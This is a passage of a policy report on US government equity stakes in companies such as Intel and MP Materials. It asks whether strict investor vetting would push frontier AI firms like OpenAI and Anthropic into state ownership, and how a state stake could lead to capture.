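Intel's directors found the government's terms unattractive, according to their minutes of August 20, but approved a deal two days later. Paisner calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. The Los Angeles Times column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), which is very critical of both sides, reports that the government's term sheet asked for a warrant over another 9.9 percent of Intel. The final warrant covers about half that, which gives some support to the lawyers' account, though Intel could have won concessions while still acting under a threat.

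In September, the chip designer Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel.

### Did Intel lack private capital?

SoftBank and Nvidia together promised to invest $7 billion in Intel, more than the $5.7 billion the government paid at closing. SoftBank made its commitment before the government's deal was final and agreed to pay a higher price per share. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said "I don't need the grant" in a Commerce Department video quoted in Reuters' *Intel warns US stake could hurt international sales, future grants* (2025).

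These facts are weaker evidence than they look. Tan spoke in a video made by the department that had just become an Intel shareholder. According to the Wall Street Journal report, SoftBank wanted to please Trump. Nvidia invested only after the government had a financial interest in Intel's success. In *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, Kasanmascheff cites a person familiar with the talks who said Intel needed the money because its revenues were falling.

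Intel needed customers' confidence as well as money. An expert cited in PBS's *What economic and policy experts think about the U.S. government’s stake* describes a vicious circle in which customers doubted that Intel could produce chips reliably, so they did not place the orders that would have paid for production. A government stake might break the circle if customers take it as a promise that Intel will survive. The state's money would then bring in private capital, as some researchers think the Treasury's investments did for banks.

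Intel could probably have raised several billion dollars without the government. It is much less clear that investors would have paid for the large American factories the government wanted, because Intel was already delaying one for lack of customers.

There is no sign that owner vetting caused this. Unlike a bank, a US chipmaker does not need approval for each large shareholder. Foreign buyers may face a national security review, but SoftBank's $2 billion purchase, only about 2 percent of a company worth some $110 billion, went through. No account of the deal mentions an investor who walked away because of an ownership rule. Intel's case therefore lacks the first two steps of the five-step chain from vetting to state power, in which vetting makes ownership burdensome and investors withdraw.

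The later steps apply only partly to Intel. The company did need capital, but the government could have supplied it without buying shares, because it had already promised the same money as grants. Intel resembles U.S. Steel more than the banks of 2008, because officials controlled something the company wanted and asked for equity before handing it over.

### Does the rise in Intel's shares prove that the policy worked?

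The government's holding has made a large gain on paper, though its value has swung widely.

| Date | Intel share price | Value of 433.3 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (deal price) | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| April 24, 2026 | $82.54 | $36 billion |
| June 30, 2026 | $142.35 | $61.7 billion |
| Late October 2026 | About $95 | $41 billion |
| December 1, 2026 | $62.54 | $27.1 billion |

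The April value comes from Bloomberg's *US government stake in Intel has jumped 300% to US$36 billion*, the October value from a Wall Street Journal article in Mint, and the June and December values from the Los Angeles Times.

These figures count every share in the deal, including those still in escrow. Kasanmascheff reports that Intel released about 24 million shares from escrow in the nine months to late September 2026. That brought the government's outright holding to roughly 300 million shares, worth about $19 billion at the December price. The government will receive at least half of the shares still in escrow.

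A higher share price helps taxpayers only if the government sells its shares or Intel pays dividends. Even then, much of the gain is a transfer from Intel's other shareholders. Intel could have received the same grants without issuing shares, and those shareholders would then have kept the whole increase. Shifting part of Intel's ownership from pension funds and other investors to the government does not make the country as a whole richer.

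The price would also have moved without the government. The jump in April followed a much better sales forecast from Intel, and the fall in the autumn came during a wider drop in technology shares. We can't attribute the gain to the government's stake without knowing how Intel would have done if it had received the original grants instead, or money from SoftBank and Nvidia alone. Nobody can observe that, but comparing Intel's shares with those of other chipmakers would remove some of the effect of market-wide price changes.

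Some of the increase in Intel's share price could even reflect investors' expectations that officials will steer contracts to Intel or impose tariffs on its rivals, which would harm its competitors and customers.

The government's stated aim was to make more advanced chips in the United States, so better measures would be how much Intel produces there, how many outside customers its foundry has won, and whether it finishes the Ohio factory. Payment under the original grants depended on some of these results, but under the new agreement the government pays the $5.7 billion regardless.

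### How many stakes does the government hold?

Intel is the largest holding in a portfolio that has grown quickly. In late 2025, a New York Times analysis, reprinted in Reader Supported News' *$10 Billion and Counting*, found that the government held stakes, or options to take them, in at least nine companies, worth over $10 billion in public money. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, keeps a fuller list, *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, which included 30 deals worth $26.7 billion in July 2026. By late October, its count had reached 43 deals worth about $30 billion, according to Mint.

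There is no official list to check these numbers against. Of the July deals, 17 were at Commerce, seven at Defense, six at the Development Finance Corporation (DFC) and two at Energy. These add up to 32, presumably because agencies shared some deals. Federal budget rules treat a purchase of shares as money spent and make little provision for recording their later value, so Roytburg could not find the gain on Intel's shares in any budget document.

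The libertarian Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* counts companies instead of deals. If a company gave warrants to the Defense Department and later gave shares to the Commerce Department, Cato would count it once, while a list of deals could count it twice. Cato also leaves out investments that the DFC makes under its normal powers, which the Council on Foreign Relations includes, because Congress authorised them in 2018.

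Both organisations count announced deals that have not closed and rights that the government may never use, so a count of 43 deals does not mean that the government owns shares in 43 companies. The dollar total can also mislead, because almost a third of it is Intel money that had already been promised as grants, and U.S. Steel's free golden share adds nothing to it.

### MP Materials and the price of rare earths

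A month before the Intel deal, the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California. Manufacturers use these metals to make strong magnets for motors, missiles and aircraft. The United States was the main producer and exporter of these magnets in the 1990s but now depends on China for them.

In magnet production, the state was filling a gap in private investment. A new American producer has to spend heavily before it sells anything, and Chinese producers are large enough to push prices down once it opens. An investor can therefore lose everything even if the mine and factory work perfectly. The United States would remain dependent on Chinese magnets while it waited for an investor willing to take that risk.

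The department bought preferred stock in MP Materials that it can convert into ordinary shares, and it received a warrant. Together these would give it about 15 percent of the company. The department also guaranteed MP Materials a minimum price of $110 per kilogram for its main rare-earth product for ten years, and promised to find buyers for all the magnets from a planned new factory.

The guaranteed price probably matters more than the shares. If the market price falls to $60 a kilogram, the government pays MP Materials the $50 difference from the guaranteed $110. Chinese producers can then no longer ruin the company by selling cheaply, which makes private investment much safer. But the guarantee also makes existing shareholders richer, and owning 15 percent of the company lets taxpayers recover part of what they give away.

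When the government took shares in Intel, it gave up conditions that encouraged domestic production. The MP Materials deal is easier to defend as a way to secure supply, because the shares were part of a package that makes domestic production profitable. However, that package exposes taxpayers to the risk of low prices for ten years and gives the company less reason to cut costs.

The obstacle to private investment was the price of the product, which would have deterred even an investor whom every regulator had approved. Owner vetting therefore does not explain this deal either.

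Many of the other deals have a similar purpose. China restricted exports of rare earths in April and October 2025, and the US government then invested more in mining and processing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests* found that nine of the first 16 deals were in critical minerals. By October 2026, Mint counted at least 16 deals in metals, minerals and other natural resources, and half of those deals included loans. In one of the largest, the Defense Department and private investors put $2.15 billion into Korea Zinc, so private capital was available for that project, at least when the government also invested.

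### Quantum computers, chip start-ups and Nvidia

The evidence of a capital shortage is more mixed in quantum computing, an early-stage technology that could eventually break much of today's encryption. In one week in May 2026, the Commerce Department announced stakes in nine companies. Most of the deals had not closed by late October, and Roytburg describes them as closer to term sheets than to signed agreements.

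The largest commitment is $1 billion to IBM, which plans to add another $1 billion and build the country's first factory for quantum chips. IBM has little need for government help in raising that money, but it may have been unwilling to risk the full cost of a factory whose products have few customers. In that case, the public money pays for a project that IBM would otherwise have postponed. A small quantum company with no profits may have a real funding gap, but investors could also be staying away because its technology is unlikely to work.

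The same question arises with xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chip production. The Commerce Department signed a non-binding letter in December 2025 to invest up to $150 million and completed the deal in June 2026. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's previous chief executive, is xLight's executive chairman, so the company had access to private investors. In October 2026 the department announced another $389 million for four semiconductor and energy companies, including the fusion companies Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems.

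After the Intel deal, reporters asked whether the government might also take a stake in Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied in August 2025 that a stake was not under consideration at that time, because Nvidia did not need financial support. Financial need was a sensible test, but the IBM deal suggests that the administration has not applied it consistently.

The government has found ways to profit from Nvidia and influence it without owning shares in the company. Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel* reports that Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from one type of chip sold to China in return for permission to export it, and later 25 percent for a more powerful type. In November 2026, when Nvidia brought back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the company said that senior US officials had reassured its board that he posed no national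 security risk.

### Does the government have the legal power?

The lawsuit over Intel could decide whether many of these stakes are lawful. Paisner filed it in Delaware in March 2026 on the company's behalf, and the government moved it to federal court in April. A judge was due to hear the case on December 10.

Paisner argues that the CHIPS Act allows the Commerce Department to give grants and loan guarantees but does not mention taking shares, and that no other law authorizes it. In his view, only Congress can make the government part-owner of a listed company. If he is right, the contract would be void and Intel would have to cancel the shares.

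The Commerce Department relies on a clause of the CHIPS Act that lets it enter into "transactions as may be necessary". It also argues that its power to decide when to pay a grant lets it ask for shares in return. This is a much broader reading of a statute than TARP required, because the law that created TARP expressly let the Treasury buy financial instruments. Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed that the government receive equity in the companies it supported under the CHIPS Act, but Congress passed the act without their proposal. A court might read this as a refusal to allow such stakes, although lawmakers reject proposals for many reasons.

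Officials in the Biden administration also had doubts about the law, according to an interview on PBS. They had a practical reason not to ask for shares, too. Foreign chipmakers such as TSMC already had profitable factories abroad and would probably have stayed there if the US had demanded a stake in return for its support.

Some lawyers think the government has at least an arguable legal right to take stakes in private companies. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* quotes Peter Harrell's view that it has "colorable legal authority" to do this far more often than it has in the past. Intel, however, told investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find all or part of its deal unauthorised.

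The government's legal authority to take stakes is clearer at some agencies than at others. Congress gave the DFC clear power to buy minority stakes, mainly for development projects abroad, and the Small Business Administration also has equity powers. But a former assistant secretary of defense argues in the Financial Times' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* that the laws behind most of the new stakes were written for loans, grants and purchases. She thinks state shareholding could help to secure supplies that private investors neglect, but criticises officials for acting without rules on when a stake is justified or how to prevent favouritism.

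It may be hard to get a court ruling on whether the government could take the shares. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes that a company that has just agreed to a deal is unlikely to challenge it. Competitors may have no right to sue, and the company's own shareholders have little reason to if the share price is rising. Paisner's suit is an exception, but it might fail because of rules on when a shareholder can sue on a company's behalf, in which case the court would not decide whether the deal was legal.

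Legal doubt also makes the stakes less useful, because a government shareholding is less likely to attract private investors if a court could cancel it next year.

### Sorting the deals by motive

Officials have given several reasons for taking the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited national security and American dominance in artificial intelligence when he announced the Intel deal. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, called it "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", a state fund that invests for profit. The table gives the most likely main motive in five cases, judging by the terms as well as the statements. One is a rescue of Spirit Airlines that Trump was considering in April 2026, which could have given the government an option on up to 90 percent of the airline.

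| Case | Likely main motive | Was private capital available? | Did owner vetting matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Strategic supply and a share of the profits | Some, though perhaps not for new US factories | No sign of it |
| MP Materials | Strategic supply | Too little while China could push prices down | No sign of it |
| IBM | Lead in a new technology | Yes, from IBM itself | No sign of it |
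| Spirit Airlines (proposal) | Rescue | Probably too little, as it was in bankruptcy | No sign of it |
| U.S. Steel | Influence in exchange for approval | Yes, from Nippon Steel | Yes, it gave the government its leverage |

The government's motive is least certain for Intel. It seems to have wanted more than a profit, because it took voting shares and a warrant that penalises the sale of the foundry. But it also dropped the milestones, which it would have kept if it had wanted only American factories. The terms may be mixed because officials put the deal together in two weeks, after the president had already decided on 10 percent.

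Vetting mattered only at U.S. Steel. At Intel, officials had a similar hold over the company because it was still waiting for their money.

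## Would strict owner vetting push frontier AI firms towards state ownership?

Frontier AI firms develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three of the American ones depend on outside investors: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Elon Musk's xAI, which has merged with SpaceX. Google and Meta fund their models largely from the profits of their other businesses. No US law requires every investor to get approval before buying a large holding in one of these firms, although CFIUS can review purchases by foreigners. If Congress passed such a law, its effect would depend on who supplies the money now and how easily the firms could replace it.

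### Who pays for frontier AI

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, which together made up 90 percent of the round. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* (the headline is in Singapore dollars), $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI going public or achieving artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined point at which AI can do most human work. The other $12 billion came from venture capital firms, asset managers, Abu Dhabi's MGX and individuals, who invested more than $3 billion through banks.

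Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May and then listed its shares on the stock market in November. The main recent rounds are these:

| Round | Amount raised | Valuation | Investors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks |
| OpenAI, November 2026 (first part) | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | Coatue, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank, MGX |
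| Anthropic, November 2026 (listing and private placement) | $107.3 billion | $1.5 trillion | Stock market investors, seven technology firms |

*OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the figures for May, and *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives Anthropic's November valuation.

Technology firms have a commercial reason to invest in AI firms, because those firms are also their customers. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. After the listing, Amazon held about 14.7 percent of Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, held about 13.7 percent. In April, Google also committed to invest up to $40 billion more, of which $30 billion depends on milestones (Fortune, 2026).

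Gulf investors appear in many of these deals but supply much less of the money. MGX can have supplied at most about $9 billion, or 7 percent, of OpenAI's March round, because the three large companies and the individuals account for the rest. Gulf investors supplied a larger share at xAI, where Humain, a Saudi AI company, put $3 billion into a $20 billion round in February (Nairametrics 2026).

### Why OpenAI raised less in the autumn

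OpenAI sought $30 billion or more in September at a $1.4 trillion valuation. By November 6 it had received about $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and it expected to raise $20 billion at most. CNBC later reported that the round totaled $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

Owner vetting does not seem to have caused this shortfall. Bloomberg's report in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, points to falling AI share prices, worries about firms' spending on data centres, and possible new obstacles to building them after the midterm elections. The investors most likely to concern a vetting authority still took part. SoftBank and MGX both invested, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, and Bloomberg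 reported that a group from the United Arab Emirates also joined. Some foreign funds may have stayed away because they expected trouble from CFIUS, and they would have left no record. But the price fell for everyone, and fear of a security review would not explain why American funds also wanted to pay less.

The US government did not buy the shares that OpenAI failed to sell. OpenAI accepted a smaller funding round at a lower price, though its valuation was about 47 percent higher than in March.

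### State stakes without vetting or a shortage

Politicians and AI firms have been discussing state shareholding for reasons unrelated to a shortage of capital. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pitched the idea to the Trump administration in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint, and officials had been discussing it internally since early that year. In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI companies and could pay the returns directly to citizens. In June, Trump told reporters that AI firms might give "pieces" of themselves to the American public.

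Around the start of July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in talks to give the government 5 percent of its shares before a stock market listing. Hindustan Times explains that the shares would probably go into a public investment fund. One possible model is Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI also suggested that other leading AI firms contribute shares.

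At OpenAI's autumn valuation, a 5 percent stake would be worth $62.5 billion, about twice the combined value of all the government's equity deals since January 2025. But OpenAI would apparently donate the shares, so it would receive no capital for them.

OpenAI had other things to gain. It had just delayed the wider launch of a new model at the administration's request, and it was preparing to sell shares to a public worried about losing jobs to AI. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Reuters that a government stake could reassure investors who feared future regulation. He also warned that other countries might demand stakes of their own before letting AI firms sell there.

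Anthropic did not make a similar offer. Trump had named it in June along with OpenAI and xAI, but Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) described it as "sitting it out". In July, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that the two sides had not discussed a government stake, so Anthropic had no proposal to refuse. Anthropic has instead suggested a "digital dividend", a tax on AI companies that would be paid out to Americans. This would share the profits without giving officials shareholder votes.

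Senator Bernie Sanders wants the votes as well. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) sets out the terms of the bill he released in June:

- AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in shares, giving the public half of each company.
- A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business, and only the AI business would pay.
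- The president would appoint a seven-member board to oversee the fund, subject to Senate approval.
- Congress could spend 5 percent of the shares' average value each year on payments to citizens and on needs such as housing and health care.
- The fund could not sell its shares or bail out AI companies.

Sanders argues that public voting rights would let Americans stop AI developments that harm them. He estimates that his proposed fund would hold nearly $7 trillion, according to *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (Cappelletti, 2026). Five percent of that each year would be about $350 billion, enough for the $1,000 per person he initially expects. But the fund could raise this money only from dividends, and firms that lose money seldom pay any. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, even without counting the shares it gave its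 staff.

Under the bill, the state would take half of each firm without investing any money in it. Private investors might then fear a second levy, even though the first was meant to be the only one, and hold back their money. In that case, the state's stake would cause the shortage of private capital, the reverse of the order this theory of vetting predicts.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass. Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth* describes measures they are preparing on electricity costs, safety assessments and liability for harm, but none on public ownership.

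By early December 2026, the talks had apparently not produced a government stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, but Trump was considering one in Nvidia. "Maybe I should do it," he told the New York Post, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). White House officials said on December 1 that people should take the idea seriously, though he had not raised it with the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia does not need government aid, as Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports. Trump himself worried that someone might accuse the government of insider trading, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Nvidia is one of the most valuable companies in the world, so Trump's interest in a stake does not depend on private investors withdrawing.

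### Would investors withdraw?

A law that vets investors by the percentage they own would affect few investors in firms this large. At Alder, the hypothetical bank with $100 million of equity, an investor who stopped at 9.9 percent could supply only $11 million. At OpenAI's March valuation, 9.9 percent of the shares cost $84 billion. Amazon's entire $50 billion bought less than 6 percent of the company, and Nvidia's $30 billion bought about 3.5 percent. Some investors already held shares, so their total stakes are larger. Microsoft's older stake in OpenAI is big enough that a bank-style law might well cover it, but OpenAI has already received Microsoft's money.

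The Federal Reserve's bank rules also consider business ties, which are extensive here. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned 48 percent of its revenue through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But those ties create a presumption of control only if the investor also holds at least 5 percent of a class of voting securities. Amazon has no votes at Anthropic, no board seat and no right to send a board observer.

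Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows how the company raises money without giving investors control. Its business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no votes. The founders' company has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the directors.

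Amazon could increase its share of Anthropic to 23.8 percent if it converted all its notes, according to TechCrunch figures in Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*. That is still below one-third of total equity, the level at which the Fed presumes that an investor without votes controls a bank. The largest investors have in effect already accepted the terms that private equity funds accepted from banks. They also earn money by supplying the firms, and a company that expects $110 billion of orders will probably accept extensive paperwork.

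A stricter law could change this. The Bank Holding Company Act makes a company that controls a bank give up its non-financial businesses. If an AI law counted Amazon's contracts with Anthropic as control and applied a similar rule, Amazon would have to choose between Anthropic and its retail business, and it would obviously keep the retail business. Congress might want such a separation to stop cloud companies from dominating AI, but this would exclude the investors who supply most of the money.

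Foreign funds have more reason to worry about an approval requirement, because the authority might reject them regardless of the terms they accepted. Some would take nonvoting shares, but others also want computing contracts or access to technology, and a government concerned about security might object to those more than to the shares.

### Could other private money replace them?

Anthropic's listing, which raised $81.3 billion, shows that the stock market can supply more capital than a vetting law would probably exclude. In early October, investors thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates after a briefing on its finances, and again after the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 6.4 percent on November 5. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that some investors were then considering a valuation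 of $1.1 trillion.

Two weeks later, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had expected to charge. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day. At that price, the same sale would have raised about $14 billion more. Anthropic also sold another $26 billion of stock privately to a group that included Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

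A stock market listing spreads a firm's shares among so many buyers that few come near any ownership threshold. At Anthropic, even someone who bought every ordinary share on offer could not outvote the founders. Vetting would therefore do little to limit how much a listed AI firm could raise from the public.

OpenAI cannot use this route yet, because it has postponed its listing, probably until 2027. Investors may also offer less money by then. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* notes that SpaceX had raised about $75 billion in June, so the two firms together raised more than $150 billion from stock market investors within six months.

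Firms can also borrow from their suppliers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes notes to the chipmaker Broadcom that cover rent for chips, with interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If the full $42 billion were outstanding for five years at 9 percent a year, the debt would grow to about $65 billion.

Debt has no votes, so it avoids owner vetting, but it makes the firm more fragile. A firm that replaces equity with debt could develop the debt overhang that banks had in 2008, when part of any new equity would have benefited existing creditors. A law intended to make AI firms safer could therefore make a later rescue more likely. The rescue might come years after the law, so a study of only the first funding round after vetting began would miss it.

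### Could the firms spend less?

AI firms have promised to buy a lot of computing capacity in advance, which limits how quickly they can cut costs. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in purchase and lease obligations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO*. If it spends less with Amazon than it promised, it has to pay the difference. OpenAI has said it will spend more than $1.4 trillion on infrastructure over several years.

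Still, a firm can delay new commitments, raise prices or drop unprofitable products. OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, in March, though the company had just raised $122 billion. It also introduced advertising in ChatGPT, though Altman had called advertising a "last resort". These steps would not cover a loss of more than $10 billion a quarter, but they could give the firm time to find other investors.

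A smaller budget would probably slow progress on new models. Whether the government would treat that as an emergency depends on its view of AI. Officials worried about safety might welcome the delay, while those who see AI as a race against China would be much more likely to step in.

### Would the government buy shares?

If vetting caused a shortage of private investment, the government could end the shortage by changing the rule, which would cost less than buying shares. The Fed did something similar in September 2008, when it relaxed its policy on minority investors in banks three weeks before the Treasury announced that it would buy bank shares. An AI vetting authority could let a foreign fund invest without voting rights, approve well-known investors in advance or raise the shareholding at which vetting begins.

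Loans are another option. In 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might back loans for data centres. Altman then said that the company did not want federal guarantees, and Friar said she had meant a plan for the whole industry. A firm short of money might reconsider such guarantees. The government could also sign a long contract for AI services, which a bank would accept as evidence that the firm could repay a loan.

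If the government wants control, it may need neither shares nor loans. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones. The government later lifted the restriction after Anthropic gave assurances that it had made immediate fixes. The government had therefore forced a frontier AI firm to withdraw its main products worldwide without owning any of the firm.

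The Trump administration is unusually keen on taking equity, and might do so even where a loan would be enough. A different administration facing the same funding gap might not, so it is difficult to treat state ownership as a consequence of vetting.

### An illustrative gap in a $122 billion round

Suppose a vetting law had excluded some investors from OpenAI's March round, nobody had replaced them, and the government had bought their shares at the same price. The percentages are only illustrative.

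| | 15 percent excluded | 30 percent excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Funding gap | $18.3 billion | $36.6 billion |
| Gap as a share of all federal equity deals since January 2025 (about $30 billion) | 61 percent | 122 percent |
| Government's stake in OpenAI | 2.1 percent | 4.3 percent |
| Gap if other investors replaced half the money | $9.2 billion | $18.3 billion |

Both percentages are plausible. Humain contributed 15 percent of xAI's round. A ban on all foreign money would have removed between a quarter and a third of OpenAI's round, made up of SoftBank's $30 billion and whatever MGX invested.

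The gaps are large for the government but small for OpenAI. Even with 30 percent excluded, the state would own less than the 5 percent that OpenAI has reportedly offered to give away. Such a stake would give the state little voting power, though the firm might defer to a shareholder that also regulates it and that it might ask for money again.

At OpenAI's third-quarter rate of loss, $18.3 billion would cover about five months and $36.6 billion about ten. This measure leaves out some of OpenAI's spending, such as pay in shares. The firm's autumn round fell $10 billion to $15 billion short of its target, not far below the smaller gap of $18.3 billion. It carried on without public money.

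The government would probably need an act of Congress to fill even the smaller gap of $18.3 billion. It paid for its Intel shares with grants that Congress had already funded, but that deal was less than half as large, and Congress has funded no similar grant for OpenAI. Agencies might find a few billion dollars in defence or energy programmes, though the lawsuit over Intel shows that their authority to buy shares is uncertain.

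Congress can act fast in a crisis, as it did in 2008, when it took two weeks to pass the law that created TARP. But a shortage of capital at one AI firm would be less frightening than the collapse of the banking system, and many voters would ask why the public should pay for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Lawmakers might well prefer to relax the vetting law that had caused the shortage.

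If an AI firm donated shares to the government, the government would not need to find money to buy them, although it would still need legal authority to hold them. The state can therefore become a shareholder more easily when the firm is rich enough to give shares away than when it is short of capital.

### When the claim becomes plausible

Vetting would lead to state ownership only if investors withdrew, other private money was unavailable, the firm could not cut its spending enough, and the government chose to take equity. The chance of all four would be one in 16 if each had an even chance and they were independent, but they are not independent, because the same event could cause several at once.

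A severe market crash is the most obvious example. Investors would have less money, a stock market listing might become impossible and lenders would demand much higher interest, while the firm's commitments to buy computing capacity would stay the same. At the listing price, Anthropic's shares were worth more than its $895 billion of obligations, but after a two-thirds fall they would be worth about $500 billion. The obligations are mostly payments for future services, unlike a bank's debts, but new investors would still worry that their money would go straight to suppliers.

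The state's stake would also be much larger in a crash. In March, investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new funding. If that value fell by 80 percent to $146 billion and OpenAI still needed $122 billion, a government that supplied the full amount would own more than 45 percent of the firm.

Vetting would be only a minor cause of a government share purchase if no private investor wanted to buy. It would matter more if American investors had run out of cash and the law kept out foreign funds that still had some, as a Gulf fund with oil income might. The November fall in technology shares was far too mild to test this, since Anthropic completed the largest listing in history two weeks later.

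A ban on foreign money could have a similar effect on a firm that relied heavily on it and could not yet list its shares. The ban would have to cover nonvoting shares too, or foreign funds could give up their votes and invest anyway. The funding gap would be more serious if Congress imposed the ban suddenly during a funding round than if it gave firms a few years to find other investors.

A rule separating AI firms from their suppliers would remove far more funding. Amazon and Nvidia promised $80 billion in OpenAI's March round, almost two-thirds of the total. Few other investors could provide that much, and a law that excluded both companies might force OpenAI to list early or cut its plans drastically. State ownership would become realistic if Congress had already authorised the government to buy shares and the government also refused to let American AI development slow down.

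Vetting could also give the state a stake where there was no shortage of private investors, as it did at U.S. Steel. A law that required approval for large investments would let officials ask for shares every time an AI firm raised money from a major investor. The U.S. Steel review lasted a year and a half. OpenAI would lose about $65 billion in that time if it kept losing money at its third-quarter rate, so it would have a strong reason to agree to the officials' terms early.

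## How could a state stake in a frontier AI firm lead to capture?

If a government acquired shares in a frontier AI firm through a bargain over approval, a rescue or a gift, it could capture the firm, or the firm could capture the government. The US government does not yet seem to hold any such shares, so the evidence on these dangers comes from other industries. That evidence is quite good on political interference in business decisions but much more limited on the misuse of AI.

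### A regulator with shares to lose

Suppose the government held 5 percent of OpenAI, worth $62.5 billion at the autumn valuation, and a safety rule would delay the firm's new models and cut its value by 10 percent. The state would lose $6.25 billion on paper, so officials might weaken or postpone the rule. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the Cato Institute, described this to CBS News as a referee acquiring "a personal stake in the teams".

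However, the government already has a financial interest in every profitable company, because it taxes them. At the federal rate of 21 percent, it collects $21 for every $79 of profit that shareholders keep. If OpenAI's shares are worth $1.25 trillion because investors expect after-tax profits of that value, the expected tax is worth about $332 billion. A 10 percent fall would then cost the government $33 billion in tax, and the shares would add less than a fifth to that loss. (This overstates the tax, since firms can deduct past losses and would earn some of their profits abroad.)

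Once a company is listed, however, its shares have a public price, and an official whose decision cut the value of the state's stake by $6 billion in an afternoon would read about it the next morning. Officials get no such daily report on the tax the company may pay in 2040. The stake might therefore affect their decisions more than its size suggests.

Paying the returns to citizens could increase the pressure. If Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed fund paid each American $1,000 a year, a rule that cut the value of its AI shares by 10 percent would eventually reduce the payment by about $100. The rule might also prevent an accident that would have harmed citizens, but they would notice the smaller payment and might never know that the rule had prevented an accident.

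There is little direct evidence that a government has relaxed a rule to protect its shares. According to the Cato Institute, President Trump announced a 10 percent stake in the mining company Trilogy Metals in October 2025, along with faster approval of an Alaskan road that the company stands to benefit from. His administration wanted more domestic mining anyway, so it might have approved the road without the stake. Some Democrats in Congress have asked for documents on this and other deals because they worry that the government's shareholdings could influence permits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *State Capitalism in America* reports that the departments buying shares have promised to use state power to raise the shares' value.

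The 2008 bank rescue is a better-documented case, but there state ownership affected supervision by making officials eager to sell. Regulators let the largest banks repay the Treasury on easier terms partly because the government wanted to reduce its stakes.

Shares could also help a government that wants stricter rules. According to the Cato Institute, former Federal Trade Commission official Doug Farrar said the new stakes in the AI supply chain could give a future president leverage over the industry. He thought that leverage would be especially useful to a Democrat who wanted to regulate the industry seriously.

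### Cheap loans from political banks

The best evidence on how politicians use companies they control comes from state-owned banks, because researchers can compare thousands of similar loans. Sapienza (2004), in *The effects of government ownership on bank lending*, examined credit lines that 85 Italian banks gave to companies between 1991 and 1995. Until 1993, a committee chose the heads of the state-owned banks, and political parties held seats on it according to their strength in parliament. The committee made 131 appointments in three meetings in 1992.

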